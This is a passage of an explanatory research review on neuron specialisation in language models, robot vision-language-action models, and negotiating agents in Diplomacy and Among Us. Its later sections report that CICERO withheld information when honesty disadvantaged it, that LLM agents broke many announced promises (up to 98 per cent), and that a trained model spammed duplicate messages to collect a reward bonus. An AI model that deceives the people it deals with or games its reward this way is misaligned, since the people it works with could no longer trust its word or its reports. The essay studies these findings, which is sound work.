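where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each prompt. $L$ measures the model's preference for the original answer, here the raw score for "are" minus the raw score for "is". The last term is the gradient, which shows how fast $L$ changes as the activation changes. Two ordinary runs provide the activations, and one round of backpropagation provides the gradients for every neuron.

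Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Activation on "keys" | Activation on "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Only neuron A both responds substantially differently to the two nouns and has a substantial effect on the verb. Neuron B's activation differs most between the nouns but has almost no effect on the verb, while neuron C strongly affects the verb but has nearly the same activation for both nouns. If the model originally scored "are" 3 points higher, patching neuron A should reduce that difference to about 2. This is an estimate because the gradient gives the slope at one point, and the true relationship may be curved.

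A localiser like the one AlKhamissi's team used ranks neurons only by how their activations differ, so it could put neuron B first. The gradient corrects for this, but researchers still need to disable the high-scoring neurons to confirm that they matter.

### Four kinds of task in six large models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied attribution patching to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each of which corresponds to a network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning.

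Each task used pairs of prompts with different correct answers. A subtraction problem might change from "132 - 129" to "130 - 129". In a social task, Ali wins a competition in one version and loses it in the other, and the model has to say how Ali feels. Han and colleagues kept only pairs where the model answered both versions correctly, and found the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores for each task.

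The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. In Qwen2.5-32B, where each list has about 1,770 neurons, these percentages would mean about 400 shared neurons for tasks in the same domain and 100 for tasks in different domains. Two random lists would share about two neurons. Tasks in different domains therefore share some important neurons, but far fewer than tasks in the same domain. Grouping the tasks automatically by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains.

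To test whether the neurons mattered, the team ran the model on a second task while setting the top neurons from the first task to the activations they would have had on the second task's alternative prompt. If the second task depends on the same neurons, this should push the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

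| Domain of the disabled neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Disabling neurons from other domains lowered scores on language tasks by only 0.4 points on average. Language and reasoning therefore show the double dissociation that was missing from the earlier work. Disabling the social reasoning neurons affected social tasks more than other tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

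Disabling language neurons may have had little effect on reasoning partly because of how the experiment disabled them. The two versions of a sum have the same grammar, so a neuron that handles grammar should have nearly the same activation on both, and swapping one value for the other would change little. Han and colleagues also tried setting neurons to zero or to their average activation in Qwen2.5-32B, which avoids this problem. Tasks outside language still lost only 0.7 points with zeros and 0.6 with averages. But the drop on language tasks shrank from 19.6 points with swapping to 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with averages. Swapping does more harm because it adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one.

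The choice of paired prompts may also explain why these models could still reason, while the models in the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues produced gibberish. Comparing sentences with non-words can pick out units that a model needs to read anything. Comparing "key" with "keys" picks out neurons that help choose between "is" and "are", which a model can lose and still understand a question about physics. In one demonstration with Qwen2.5-32B, disabling language neurons led to grammatical mistakes in an otherwise correct answer about an old rubber band. Disabling neurons for physical reasoning made the physics wrong but left the grammar intact.

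Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, so they might share neurons because of their wording rather than the reasoning they require. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model that could do the language tasks but failed the others. They found a clear grouping only for language. They also measured how similar the prompts were in meaning. This similarity seems to account for some of the overlap, since controlling for it left a much smaller effect than controlling only for similar words. However, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than it would predict.

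The separation also depends on how many neurons count as important. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them for the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 per cent. Disabling the top 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it. The most important neurons are fairly specialised, but many others contribute to several kinds of task.

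### Is there a single part for language?

Hanna and colleagues found less evidence of a unified language system. They compared tasks that test grammar and word meanings with tasks that use language to recall facts or reason, such as naming the capital of France or remembering which box contains an apple. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that can do the task when the rest of the network receives misleading input.

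If $m$ is the full model's score, $m_\emptyset$ its score with everything corrupted and $m_C$ its score with only the circuit intact, then the circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}.$$

Suppose a model's preference for the right verb is 0.8 normally and −0.8 when its input is corrupted. A circuit's faithfulness is the fraction of this 1.6 gap that it recovers by itself. A circuit that achieves 0.56 recovers 1.36, so its faithfulness is $1.36/1.6 = 0.85$, the minimum the researchers accepted. Unlike ablation, which shows only that a part is necessary, this test shows that a circuit is sufficient for a task.

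In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the typical overlap between two circuits for grammar or word meaning was 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent between one of these circuits and a circuit for reasoning or recall. These figures do not suggest a single shared language system. Every circuit also used all of the network's feed-forward blocks, so any specialisation must lie in the connections between these blocks or in the neurons inside them.

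Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. Circuits for grammar and word-meaning tasks typically recovered 11 per cent of the model's performance on other tasks in that group. When circuits were tested on tasks from the other group, the typical figures were 1 and 5 per cent, depending on the direction. Circuits that share few connections can therefore have related functions, although 11 per cent is a small fraction.

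Han and colleagues may have found a sharper separation because their models were much larger and they looked only at the most important neurons, whereas a circuit must include enough of the network to do nearly the whole task. When Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components instead of connections, the circuits took up about a quarter of the model.

The choice of language tasks also matters. Han and colleagues used eight, five of which test agreement, such as matching "these" with "dishes" or "Katherine" with "herself". Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different types of agreement share 15 to 23 per cent of their top units with each other, but only 6 to 8 per cent with other grammatical patterns. Some of those other patterns share few top units even with patterns in the same linguistic category. No unit was among the most important for all 67 patterns in any model. The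 apparent language units may therefore be mainly agreement units, alongside smaller groups for other aspects of grammar.

### Why training might separate functions

Saving energy may encourage specialisation in the brain, but nothing in a language model's training penalises it for using more neurons. If a model still develops specialised parts, there must be some other cause.

Han and colleagues propose that separate groups of neurons form because they reduce interference between different kinds of information. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require a model to follow the grammar, work out a suspect's motive and judge whether a bullet could have passed through a window. If the same neurons represented all of this, the information might get mixed up. Interference could also occur during learning, because an adjustment that improves the model's physics could damage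 its grammar if both depend on the same weights.

Some earlier neural networks separated functions without being instructed to. Yang and colleagues reported in 2019 that simple recurrent networks trained on several tasks developed groups of neurons that were each active in only one task. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues found that image networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed a largely separate part for each. Work by Csordás and colleagues in 2020 suggests that training only sometimes produces modules.

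These examples show that training can produce specialised parts, but not that interference is the reason. Han and colleagues analysed finished models and didn't vary the amount of interference during training. The argument about learning is also strongest when a network learns one task after another, because new training can then overwrite old skills. Language models usually learn from many kinds of text mixed together, which may reduce the pressure to keep skills apart.

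Whether interference would produce a communication subsystem depends on how much communicating conflicts with an agent's other work. When a message draws on the same beliefs as other actions, as in the two-door problem, the agent would gain little from processing them separately. Separate neurons might be more useful for distinguishing what the agent knows from what a colleague knows, but that distinction also matters outside communication.

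### No task involved an audience

The eight language tasks test agreement, the plurals of invented words, the use of words such as "any", and category names such as "gems" for sapphires. None requires a model to decide what to tell whom, so the language neurons are evidence of machinery for language but not for communication.

The social tasks are closer to communication. In one, Ali sees a candle inside a bakery, and the model has to say whether Ali believes the candle is there. An agent needs this kind of inference to judge what a listener already knows, but here the model only answers a question about Ali and doesn't have to communicate with Ali. Social reasoning also had the weakest evidence of specialisation in the study by Han and colleagues, and Jamaa and colleagues found no reliable evidence of specialisation for it.

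Attribution patching could also overlook a communication subsystem that was active throughout these experiments. Both versions of each question ask for a reply, so a neuron that helps prepare any reply for a reader would have about the same activation on both. The difference in the formula, and therefore the neuron's score, would be close to zero. To find such a neuron, researchers would need pairs of prompts that differ in whether someone else needs the information.

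These studies found specialised neurons, which is evidence against the idea that general training leaves every part of a network equally involved in everything. The strong claim is only that no part specialises in communicating, and none of these experiments tested it.

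## Robot models that output motor commands as tokens

The models in those studies answered every task in text. Robot models are a harder test of how much language and action can share, because moving an arm is much less like writing a sentence. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the can" and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks.

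### Turning a movement into tokens

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model" for a Google DeepMind model. RT-2 describes a movement by how far the gripper should travel along three axes, rotate around three axes, and open. It divides the range of each quantity into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token in the model's vocabulary. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with 7 billion parameters that does the same, but sets each range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data so that a few extreme movements don't make every bin wider.

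Suppose this range is −20 to 20 mm per step for forward movement. Each bin is then 40/256, or about 0.156 mm, wide. Counting from zero, a command to move forward 5.1 mm falls in bin

$$\left\lfloor \frac{5.1-(-20)}{40/256} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 160.6 \rfloor = 160.$$

If the software converts the bin back using its midpoint, the arm moves 5.08 mm. Suppose the other two directions have the same range, and the ranges for rotation are centred on zero. A complete command might then be:

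| Part of the command | Value | Bin |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 5.1 mm | 160 |
| Sideways | 0 mm | 128 |
| Up | −10 mm | 64 |
| Three rotations | 0° each | 128, 128, 128 |
| Gripper | Fully open | 255 |

The model generates these seven tokens one at a time, the way it generates words. RT-2 adds an eighth number that signals when the task is finished.

One version of RT-2 builds on a model that already has a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the same token can represent a quantity in an answer or a distance for the arm. The other version, like OpenVLA, overwrites the 256 least-used tokens with action tokens. Language and movement share all of RT-2's weights. When the prompt asks for a robot action, however, the surrounding software restricts the output to action tokens, so the network doesn't have to select between moving and talking.

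### Compressing smooth movements

Bins work poorly for robots that make fast, delicate movements. At 50 commands per second, one second of movement takes 350 tokens, and neighbouring commands are nearly identical. A model can therefore predict most tokens by copying earlier ones, and learns little else. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *FAST* with a small network that had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As they increased the number of steps in the curve from 25 to 800, the network's errors rose steeply, until it only repeated its first value.

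The FAST method compresses a stretch of movement much as JPEG compresses an image. It first rescales each quantity so that most values lie between −1 and 1. A discrete cosine transform then describes the movement as a sum of waves, with slow waves giving the overall shape and fast waves capturing sudden changes. FAST multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds it, which turns most of the fast waves into zeros. Finally, byte-pair encoding replaces common combinations of numbers with single tokens, as it does with common combinations of letters in text.

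For example, the standard transform turns four steps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 into 0.50, −0.22, 0.00 and −0.02, which become 5, −2, 0 and 0 after multiplying by 10 and rounding. Reversing the process gives roughly 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38. Rounding loses a little precision but leaves two zeros, which the last step can compress.

### A separate part for movement

Many recent VLAs don't use tokens to move the robot. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) report that the current default in frontier systems is for a smaller set of weights, called an action expert, to produce continuous motion using what the vision-language part, or backbone, has computed.

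The main reason to use an action expert is speed. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) compares two models from Physical Intelligence. π0-FAST takes about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement, because the whole network has to run for each token. π0, which has an action expert, can issue new plans about 10 times a second, compared with 1.3 for π0-FAST. An action expert also avoids the loss of precision from converting movements to tokens.

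The usual expert works by flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement in small steps. During training, developers mix a recorded movement $a$ with noise $\epsilon$,

$$a_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau a,$$

and the expert learns to predict the difference $a - \epsilon$ from the mixture, the images and the instruction. If the noise is −0.6 and the right command is 0.4, the difference is 1.0. Ten steps of 0.1 each would take the expert from the noise to the command.

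Designers connect the expert to the backbone in different ways. In π0.5, the expert has 300 million parameters and exchanges information with a 2.6-billion-parameter language model at every layer. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 has a separate action network with dedicated layers for reading the backbone's output. π0.7, released in April 2026, and Qwen-VLA, which handles navigation as well as moving objects, also use flow matching. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) merges vision and language more closely by feeding image patches directly into the backbone alongside words, without the usual separate image encoder, but it still uses a separate action expert.

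A vision-language model can control a robot without added parts. VLA-0 uses an unmodified model and outputs motor commands as ordinary numbers in text. Kadam and Parsa report that it outperforms several more complex designs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, though it runs at only 4 Hz.

In these robots, the specialised part, called an action expert, handles movement rather than speech. Designers built it in, so it is not evidence of what training would produce. It is still relevant to the argument that a separate communication subsystem would have little to do because the rest of the agent would supply its beliefs and goals. An action expert also relies on the rest of the network for those, and engineers still find it worth adding. However, they add it for speed and precision, which matter less for messages, since messages already consist of tokens and an agent seldom needs to send 50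 messages a second.

### How words influence movement

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for language inside OpenVLA and π0. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the network's running computation. Häon and colleagues compared these lists with the vocabulary to see which tokens each neuron makes more likely.

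Action tokens appeared among the neurons' top tokens in every layer, and most often in the last. The networks therefore don't seem to reserve their early layers for interpreting the task and their later ones for producing the movement. Robot training had repurposed fewer than a quarter of the neurons for action. In a sample of ten neurons per layer, π0 and the vision-language model it came from had about the same number of neurons with a recognisable theme, such as related words.

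Häon and colleagues then forced selected neurons to be active. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 28 per cent further on average with neurons linked to "fast" active than with neurons linked to "slow" active. On a real arm, activating neurons linked to "slow" and "low" made π0-FAST move more slowly and stay lower, but activating those linked to "fast" and "high" had little effect. Some neurons associated with words therefore influence movement, which is the most direct evidence that language and movement share machinery in these models. But the experiments measured only movement, so they don't show whether the same neurons still help the model write about speed.

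Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested how instructions affect the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered the instructions at 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO tasks and used patching to find which layers carried the effect. Both models reacted strongly when the instruction was missing, and especially when "left" became "right" or "up" became "down". They reacted much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. For GR00T, this made about as little difference as replacing a noun with a synonym. The models may often choose an object based on the scene rather than the instruction.

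GR00T's response to the instruction was concentrated in the early layers of its action network, while π0.5's was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi scored every prediction against the original recorded movement, so a robot that correctly went right when told "right" would count as wrong if the recording went left. The results therefore show that the words influence the movement, but not that the models interpret them correctly.

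The study also compared attribution patching, the quick method that Han and colleagues used to find specialised neurons, with direct patching. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.95 in GR00T but only 0.09 in π0.5, so researchers who use attribution patching on a new kind of network need to check it against direct interventions.

Putting movements into the same vocabulary as words doesn't ensure that the movement tokens reflect what the words mean. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of a real robot arm paired with human-written instructions. They estimated how well the arm's path alone identifies the verb in the instruction, such as "push" or "fold". Bins, FAST and a learned tokeniser all lost some of the path's information about the verb, and generally lost more as they compressed the path further.

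Li and colleagues then trained a tokeniser called SALT by having a frozen vision-language model reconstruct the instruction from SALT's representation of the movement, and using the model's errors to adjust the tokeniser. Robots using SALT succeeded in 71.9 per cent of simulated trials, compared with 42.7 per cent for a similar tokeniser without the language training and 31.2 per cent for FAST. Some of SALT's codes also specialised in particular actions, such as flipping. Language can therefore help organise movement, but using a single stream of tokens was not enough for this benefit.

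### Losing the ability to talk

Training on robot data often damages a model's language abilities. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision-language model PaliGemma with two robot models descended from it, π0-FAST and π0.5. On a standard set of questions about images, PaliGemma scored 53.8 per cent, π0-FAST 9.9 and π0.5 8.2. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), robot training cut another model's score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about objects in images, from 88.87 per cent to 0.04. A version of *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) trained without vision-language data scored zero on all ten tests of image understanding. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot model that could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even in text alone.

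A model that scores near zero may still have the knowledge being tested. Guessing "yes" or "no" would score far above 0.04 per cent, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form. OpenVLA's training, for example, scores only action tokens, so it doesn't encourage the model to keep producing words. The word-related neurons that Häon and colleagues found in π0 also suggest that much of a model's knowledge can survive.

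Aissi and colleagues tried to recover the lost ability by combining the weights of the original model and the robot model. They subtracted one set from the other to find how robot training had changed each layer, and then split each change into many independent components. For every component $k$, they learned a number $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1 that determined how much of the change to keep:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \sum_k \alpha_k \,(\text{change})_k.$$

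The merged version of π0.5 scored 48.7 per cent on the image questions and succeeded in 88 to 93 per cent of simulated robot tasks, close to π0.5's own results. A method that learns only one number per layer produced a model that scored 38.2 per cent on the questions but succeeded in at most 6.2 per cent of robot tasks. This suggests that the changes needed for movement and those that harm language occur in the same layers but can largely be separated within them. Merging worked less well for π0-FAST, which scored 28.9 per cent on the questions and lost some of its skill at robot tasks. Aissi and colleagues suggest this is because π0-FAST uses the same output layer for words and movements.

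### Protecting language during training

The most common remedy is to mix robot recordings with ordinary questions and captions, as Brohan and colleagues did for RT-2. The losses can then be modest. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 58.6 to 53.1 per cent. But mixing doesn't always work. *TwinBrainVLA* found that equal amounts of the two kinds of data didn't prevent the decline, and π0.5 scored badly despite training on both. *Actions as Language* (2025) reports that finding a good ratio takes many training runs.

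Mixing robot data with other data in training can also improve how well robots act. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) reports that a model trained only on robot data lost all ability to generate language and generalised worst to new robot tasks. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that adding vision-language data improved the handling of objects.

Another remedy is to control which errors can change the backbone. A new action expert starts with random weights, and backpropagation carries its early errors into the backbone. Driess and colleagues describe a robot running π0 that was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of rubbish instead. They let the expert use the backbone's activations but blocked its errors from propagating back into the backbone. In DIAL, by contrast, the receiver's errors propagate back through the message channel to train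 the sender.

The backbone still has to learn about movement. When Driess and colleagues froze it completely, the robots performed very poorly, scoring zero on some tasks. They therefore trained the backbone to predict FAST tokens as well, and used the expert to control the robot after training. The resulting models followed instructions better than π0, although the experiments didn't test conversation. *LabVLA* (2026) and *FineART* (2026) use the same technique.

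Other designers limit how much robot training can change the model, or keep its skills separate. *VLA-GSE* (2026) adds small trainable components to the original model, and its image-understanding scores stay close to what they were. *ChatVLA* (2025) uses separate feed-forward blocks and different prompts for conversation and robot control.

### What interference says about shared parts

If learning to move damages a model's language, the two skills must depend on some of the same weights. But they need not involve the same computation, because training on movement can overwrite weights that language needs even if the two skills work in unrelated ways. The effect of word-related neurons on movement and the gains from mixed training data are better evidence that language and movement share something useful.

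Han and colleagues proposed that interference might lead training to separate functions. In *ChatVLA*, the designers built in the separation. RT-2 suggests that building it in isn't always necessary, since training on both kinds of data produced a capable robot with fully shared weights. Its weights might still have specialised during training, which an ablation test could reveal. Häon and colleagues activated word-related neurons, but they didn't test whether language survives when the parts that matter most for movement are disabled.

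Using a single stream of tokens is a choice of interface, both for a robot's movements and for a text model's tool calls. The backbones of π0-FAST and π0.5 come from the same vision-language model, but π0-FAST outputs movements as tokens, while π0.5 uses a separate expert to produce them. Neither choice determines how much language and movement share inside the network, since even a separate expert can rely heavily on the representations used for language.

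These models also provide little evidence about communication, because most of them receive instructions but don't have to decide what to say. Some do produce text. π0.5 writes a short subtask before it moves, and Gemini Robotics 1.5 alternates between reasoning in words and acting. In Hi Robot, one model writes subtasks that a second carries out, so the text does reach another network, but the designers decided in advance which model writes to the other.

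If a robot saw two mugs and had to choose between picking one up and asking which one the user wanted, it would be treating a question as one of its possible actions. Tests of these robots score the tasks they complete and the questions they answer, so a robot would gain nothing by learning when to ask.

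## Language models that plan and negotiate with one network

Players of the board game Diplomacy have to decide what to say as well as what to do. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls a majority wins. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then simultaneously submit orders for their armies and fleets. A unit can support another player's attack, so allies are valuable, but promises aren't binding. In a version called Gunboat, players can't send messages and have to infer each other's intentions from moves.

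### CICERO's planner and dialogue model

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced CICERO, a Meta agent that uses separate networks for planning and for writing messages. During negotiations it repeats these steps:

1. Predict what the other players will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. Choose the orders that respond best to those predictions.
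3. Form an "intent", which combines CICERO's own planned orders with the orders it would like the recipient to give. It considers only orders that the recipient might plausibly choose.
4. Have a language model with 2.7 billion parameters write a message that fits the intent, such as "Could you support me into BUL in return?", where BUL is Bulgaria.
5. Discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would hurt CICERO's position.

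When the negotiations end, CICERO plays its latest plan. Experts judged 93 per cent of the dialogue model's messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version that didn't receive intents.

The planner assumes that each player $i$ chooses a policy $\pi_i$ to maximise

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

The first term is the player's expected gain, given the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$. The second is a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, for departing from $\tau_i$, a prediction of how a human would play after the same conversation. Suppose England promises to retreat, and $\tau_i$ gives an 80 per cent chance of retreat and a 20 per cent chance of attack. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to England than retreating and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the planner multiplies the odds of an attack by $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.7, which raises the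 chance of an attack to about 40 per cent. CICERO therefore relies less on a promise when the other player would gain by breaking it, without explicitly predicting whether the message is a lie.

The planner also helps decide what CICERO shouldn't say. For each candidate message, it predicts how the other players would respond and rejects the message if CICERO's planned orders would then be worth less. The sender in the two-door problem compares speaking with staying silent in much the same way. This filter may explain why CICERO sometimes withheld messages or left out information when an honest answer would have put it at a disadvantage, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes.

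CICERO's designers built in a dialogue model, but the planner handles much of the communication. It takes into account what others say and estimates the effect of a reply, while the dialogue model mostly puts plans into words. The planner estimates only how a message affects the current turn, so it can't plan to ask a question or explain a move to build trust for later.

### How much did talking help?

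CICERO played 40 games in an online league against opponents who didn't know they were playing an AI. It averaged a score of 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. These results don't show how much of its success came from talking.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate planning from negotiation. In each of 180 games, seven copies of CICERO played each other, and only three sent messages. These were CICERO's usual messages, only its messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Copies that sent the more successful of the first two kinds gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of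 Russia gained a copy 2.8 more centres.

CICERO also won 20 of 24 games that included two to four people, who knew that an AI was playing, but it was less persuasive than they were. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded everyone's planned orders before each negotiation and counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted it after planning something else. People followed 21.1 per cent of suggestions from other people but only 10.9 per cent of CICERO's.

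Talking may matter more in games between people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that players who discussed moves, built rapport or apologised tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlations for the eight tactics studied were modest, from 0.13 to 0.24, and don't establish that talking caused the gains. Copies of CICERO may also need to talk less than people do, because they plan in the same way and can predict one another's moves more easily.

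### One model for orders and messages

A language model can also replace the planner. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a model to choose orders one unit at a time. It outperformed CICERO with 1.5 per cent as much training data.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had general language models negotiate and choose orders in the game Diplomacy without special training for it. Their software describes the board in text and lists the legal orders. The same model writes messages during the negotiations and then its orders. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 41.2 on a score that combines survival, territory and how quickly a player wins. Gemma 3 12B did worst, averaging 29.4. Between 6 and 14 per cent of orders were invalid.

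Negotiation may have changed how these models played. Without messages, o3 outscored Kimi-K2, another strong model, by 3.1 points. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points and no longer statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies. But they don't report a test comparing the two leads, so chance could explain the change.

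These models support the weak claim, since one network negotiates and plans without a part that designers added for messages. They don't prove it, because the network could have developed its own part for messages while learning from human text, much of which people wrote to communicate. The models also played against a weak opponent, so their scores can't be compared with CICERO's results against people.

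### Promises and moves

CICERO's designers tied its messages to its planned orders, but a single model that writes both doesn't have to keep them consistent. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify promises in four models' messages and check them against the orders that followed. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 per cent.

Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. The models broke 66 to 76 per cent of their promises to support another unit, but only 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral. Support orders are hard to write correctly, and the models often got them wrong, whereas a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing.

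Simpler games make such mistakes less likely. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had agents in groups of five write a private plan, announce a move and then choose one. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements, mostly by announcing an expensive meal and ordering a cheap one, which left everyone better off. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7 per cent and ordered expensive meals. Across six games, the rate of broken announcements ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick in another.

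In the conditions with the most broken announcements, over 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the private plan, where the models had written both what they would say and the different thing they would do. This suggests that they chose the two together, although the experiment asked for both in the plan, and a written plan may not reflect the computation behind it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models departed from announced moves in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, but this result is less informative about how models choose messages because the experimenters had assigned the announcements.

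### Rewards for listening and speaking

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a grid of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors discuss what they know and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject the imposter. Each crewmate uses one language model with 1.5 billion parameters to move, talk and vote.

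Sarkar and colleagues added a separate training signal for each side of communication. Before the discussion and between messages, the software asks every crewmate whom it would vote for. The listening loss is

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau),$$

where $q$ is a vote for the real imposter and $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. Reducing this loss makes the model more likely to identify the imposter. The speaking reward is the change in the living crewmates' total probability of voting for the imposter after a message. If three crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6.

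The untrained model won fewer than 20 per cent of games. Reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards, for winning and completing tasks, raised the win rate considerably. Adding the listening loss raised it much further, and then adding the speaking reward raised it slightly. With both additions, the crewmates won about twice as often as with the game's rewards alone.

The game's rewards are a weak signal of which messages helped, because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and win because the others were right. Even when Sarkar and colleagues started from a model that could already identify imposters, training on these rewards alone soon left it voting for everyone with equal probability.

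In Eccles and colleagues' experiments on small agents, the signalling loss helped more than the listening loss. Sarkar's crewmates could already write coherent messages and often shared their suspicions without a speaking reward, which may be why listening mattered more for them. The listening loss also applies before anyone speaks, when it trains a crewmate to identify the imposter from what it has seen. Afterwards, it trains the same prediction on sightings and testimony together, so a message can serve as one more piece of evidence.

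Talking and acting also interfered with each other. Rewarding the models for choosing good moves made the tokens for those moves more likely everywhere, so the models began to produce them during discussions. Sarkar and colleagues countered this by also training the models to predict their next observation. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes adopted a rule of staying silent and voting out whoever spoke, since only the imposter would speak. Keeping one crewmate's network fixed during training prevented this.

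### One score for messages and orders

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, to play Diplomacy with messages. It negotiates by calling a tool named `send_message` and gives orders by calling another, `submit_all_orders`. The training method plays a group of 16 games from the same starting conditions and compares each game's total reward $R_i$ with the group's average:

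$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R_j.$$

If the model earns 5 points in a game and the average is 3, training makes everything it wrote in that game more likely, orders and messages alike, so a message that contributed nothing gets the same credit as an order that captured a city.

The model earned most of its reward from territory, with one point for each supply centre gained. It also earned 0.02 points for every message it sent before moving, so 50 messages were worth as much as one supply centre. Because of this bonus, the experiment doesn't show whether success in the game alone would have taught the model to negotiate. Late in training, the model began sending duplicate messages, presumably to collect the bonus.

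It also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, although these earned no reward. The diary has no audience, like the private log in the proposed ablation test. If separate parts of the network handled messages and notes, rewarding one kind of writing would be less likely to change the other, so the duplicates suggest that the two share machinery. But this was a single successful training run, and something else might have caused both kinds of repetition. The shared machinery could also be for writing tool calls in general, and a separate part could still decide what to tell other players.

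Yan and colleagues studied Qwen3's behaviour by running the transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3, and analysing Gemma's activations. This can reveal patterns in what Qwen3 wrote, but not which parts of Qwen3 produced them. Qwen3's performance also doesn't show whether it developed a separate part for negotiation.

### Passing activations instead of text

Agents can also exchange hidden states, the lists of numbers their networks compute internally. Chen and colleagues describe two early systems of small agents, CommNet and IC3Net, that combine these states into a shared representation. Such messages can work very well for a particular task, but people find them hard to interpret or check, and they tend to stop working when the task or the team changes. Many of these systems also assume that agents can send unlimited real-valued numbers, which real communication networks often can't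 carry.

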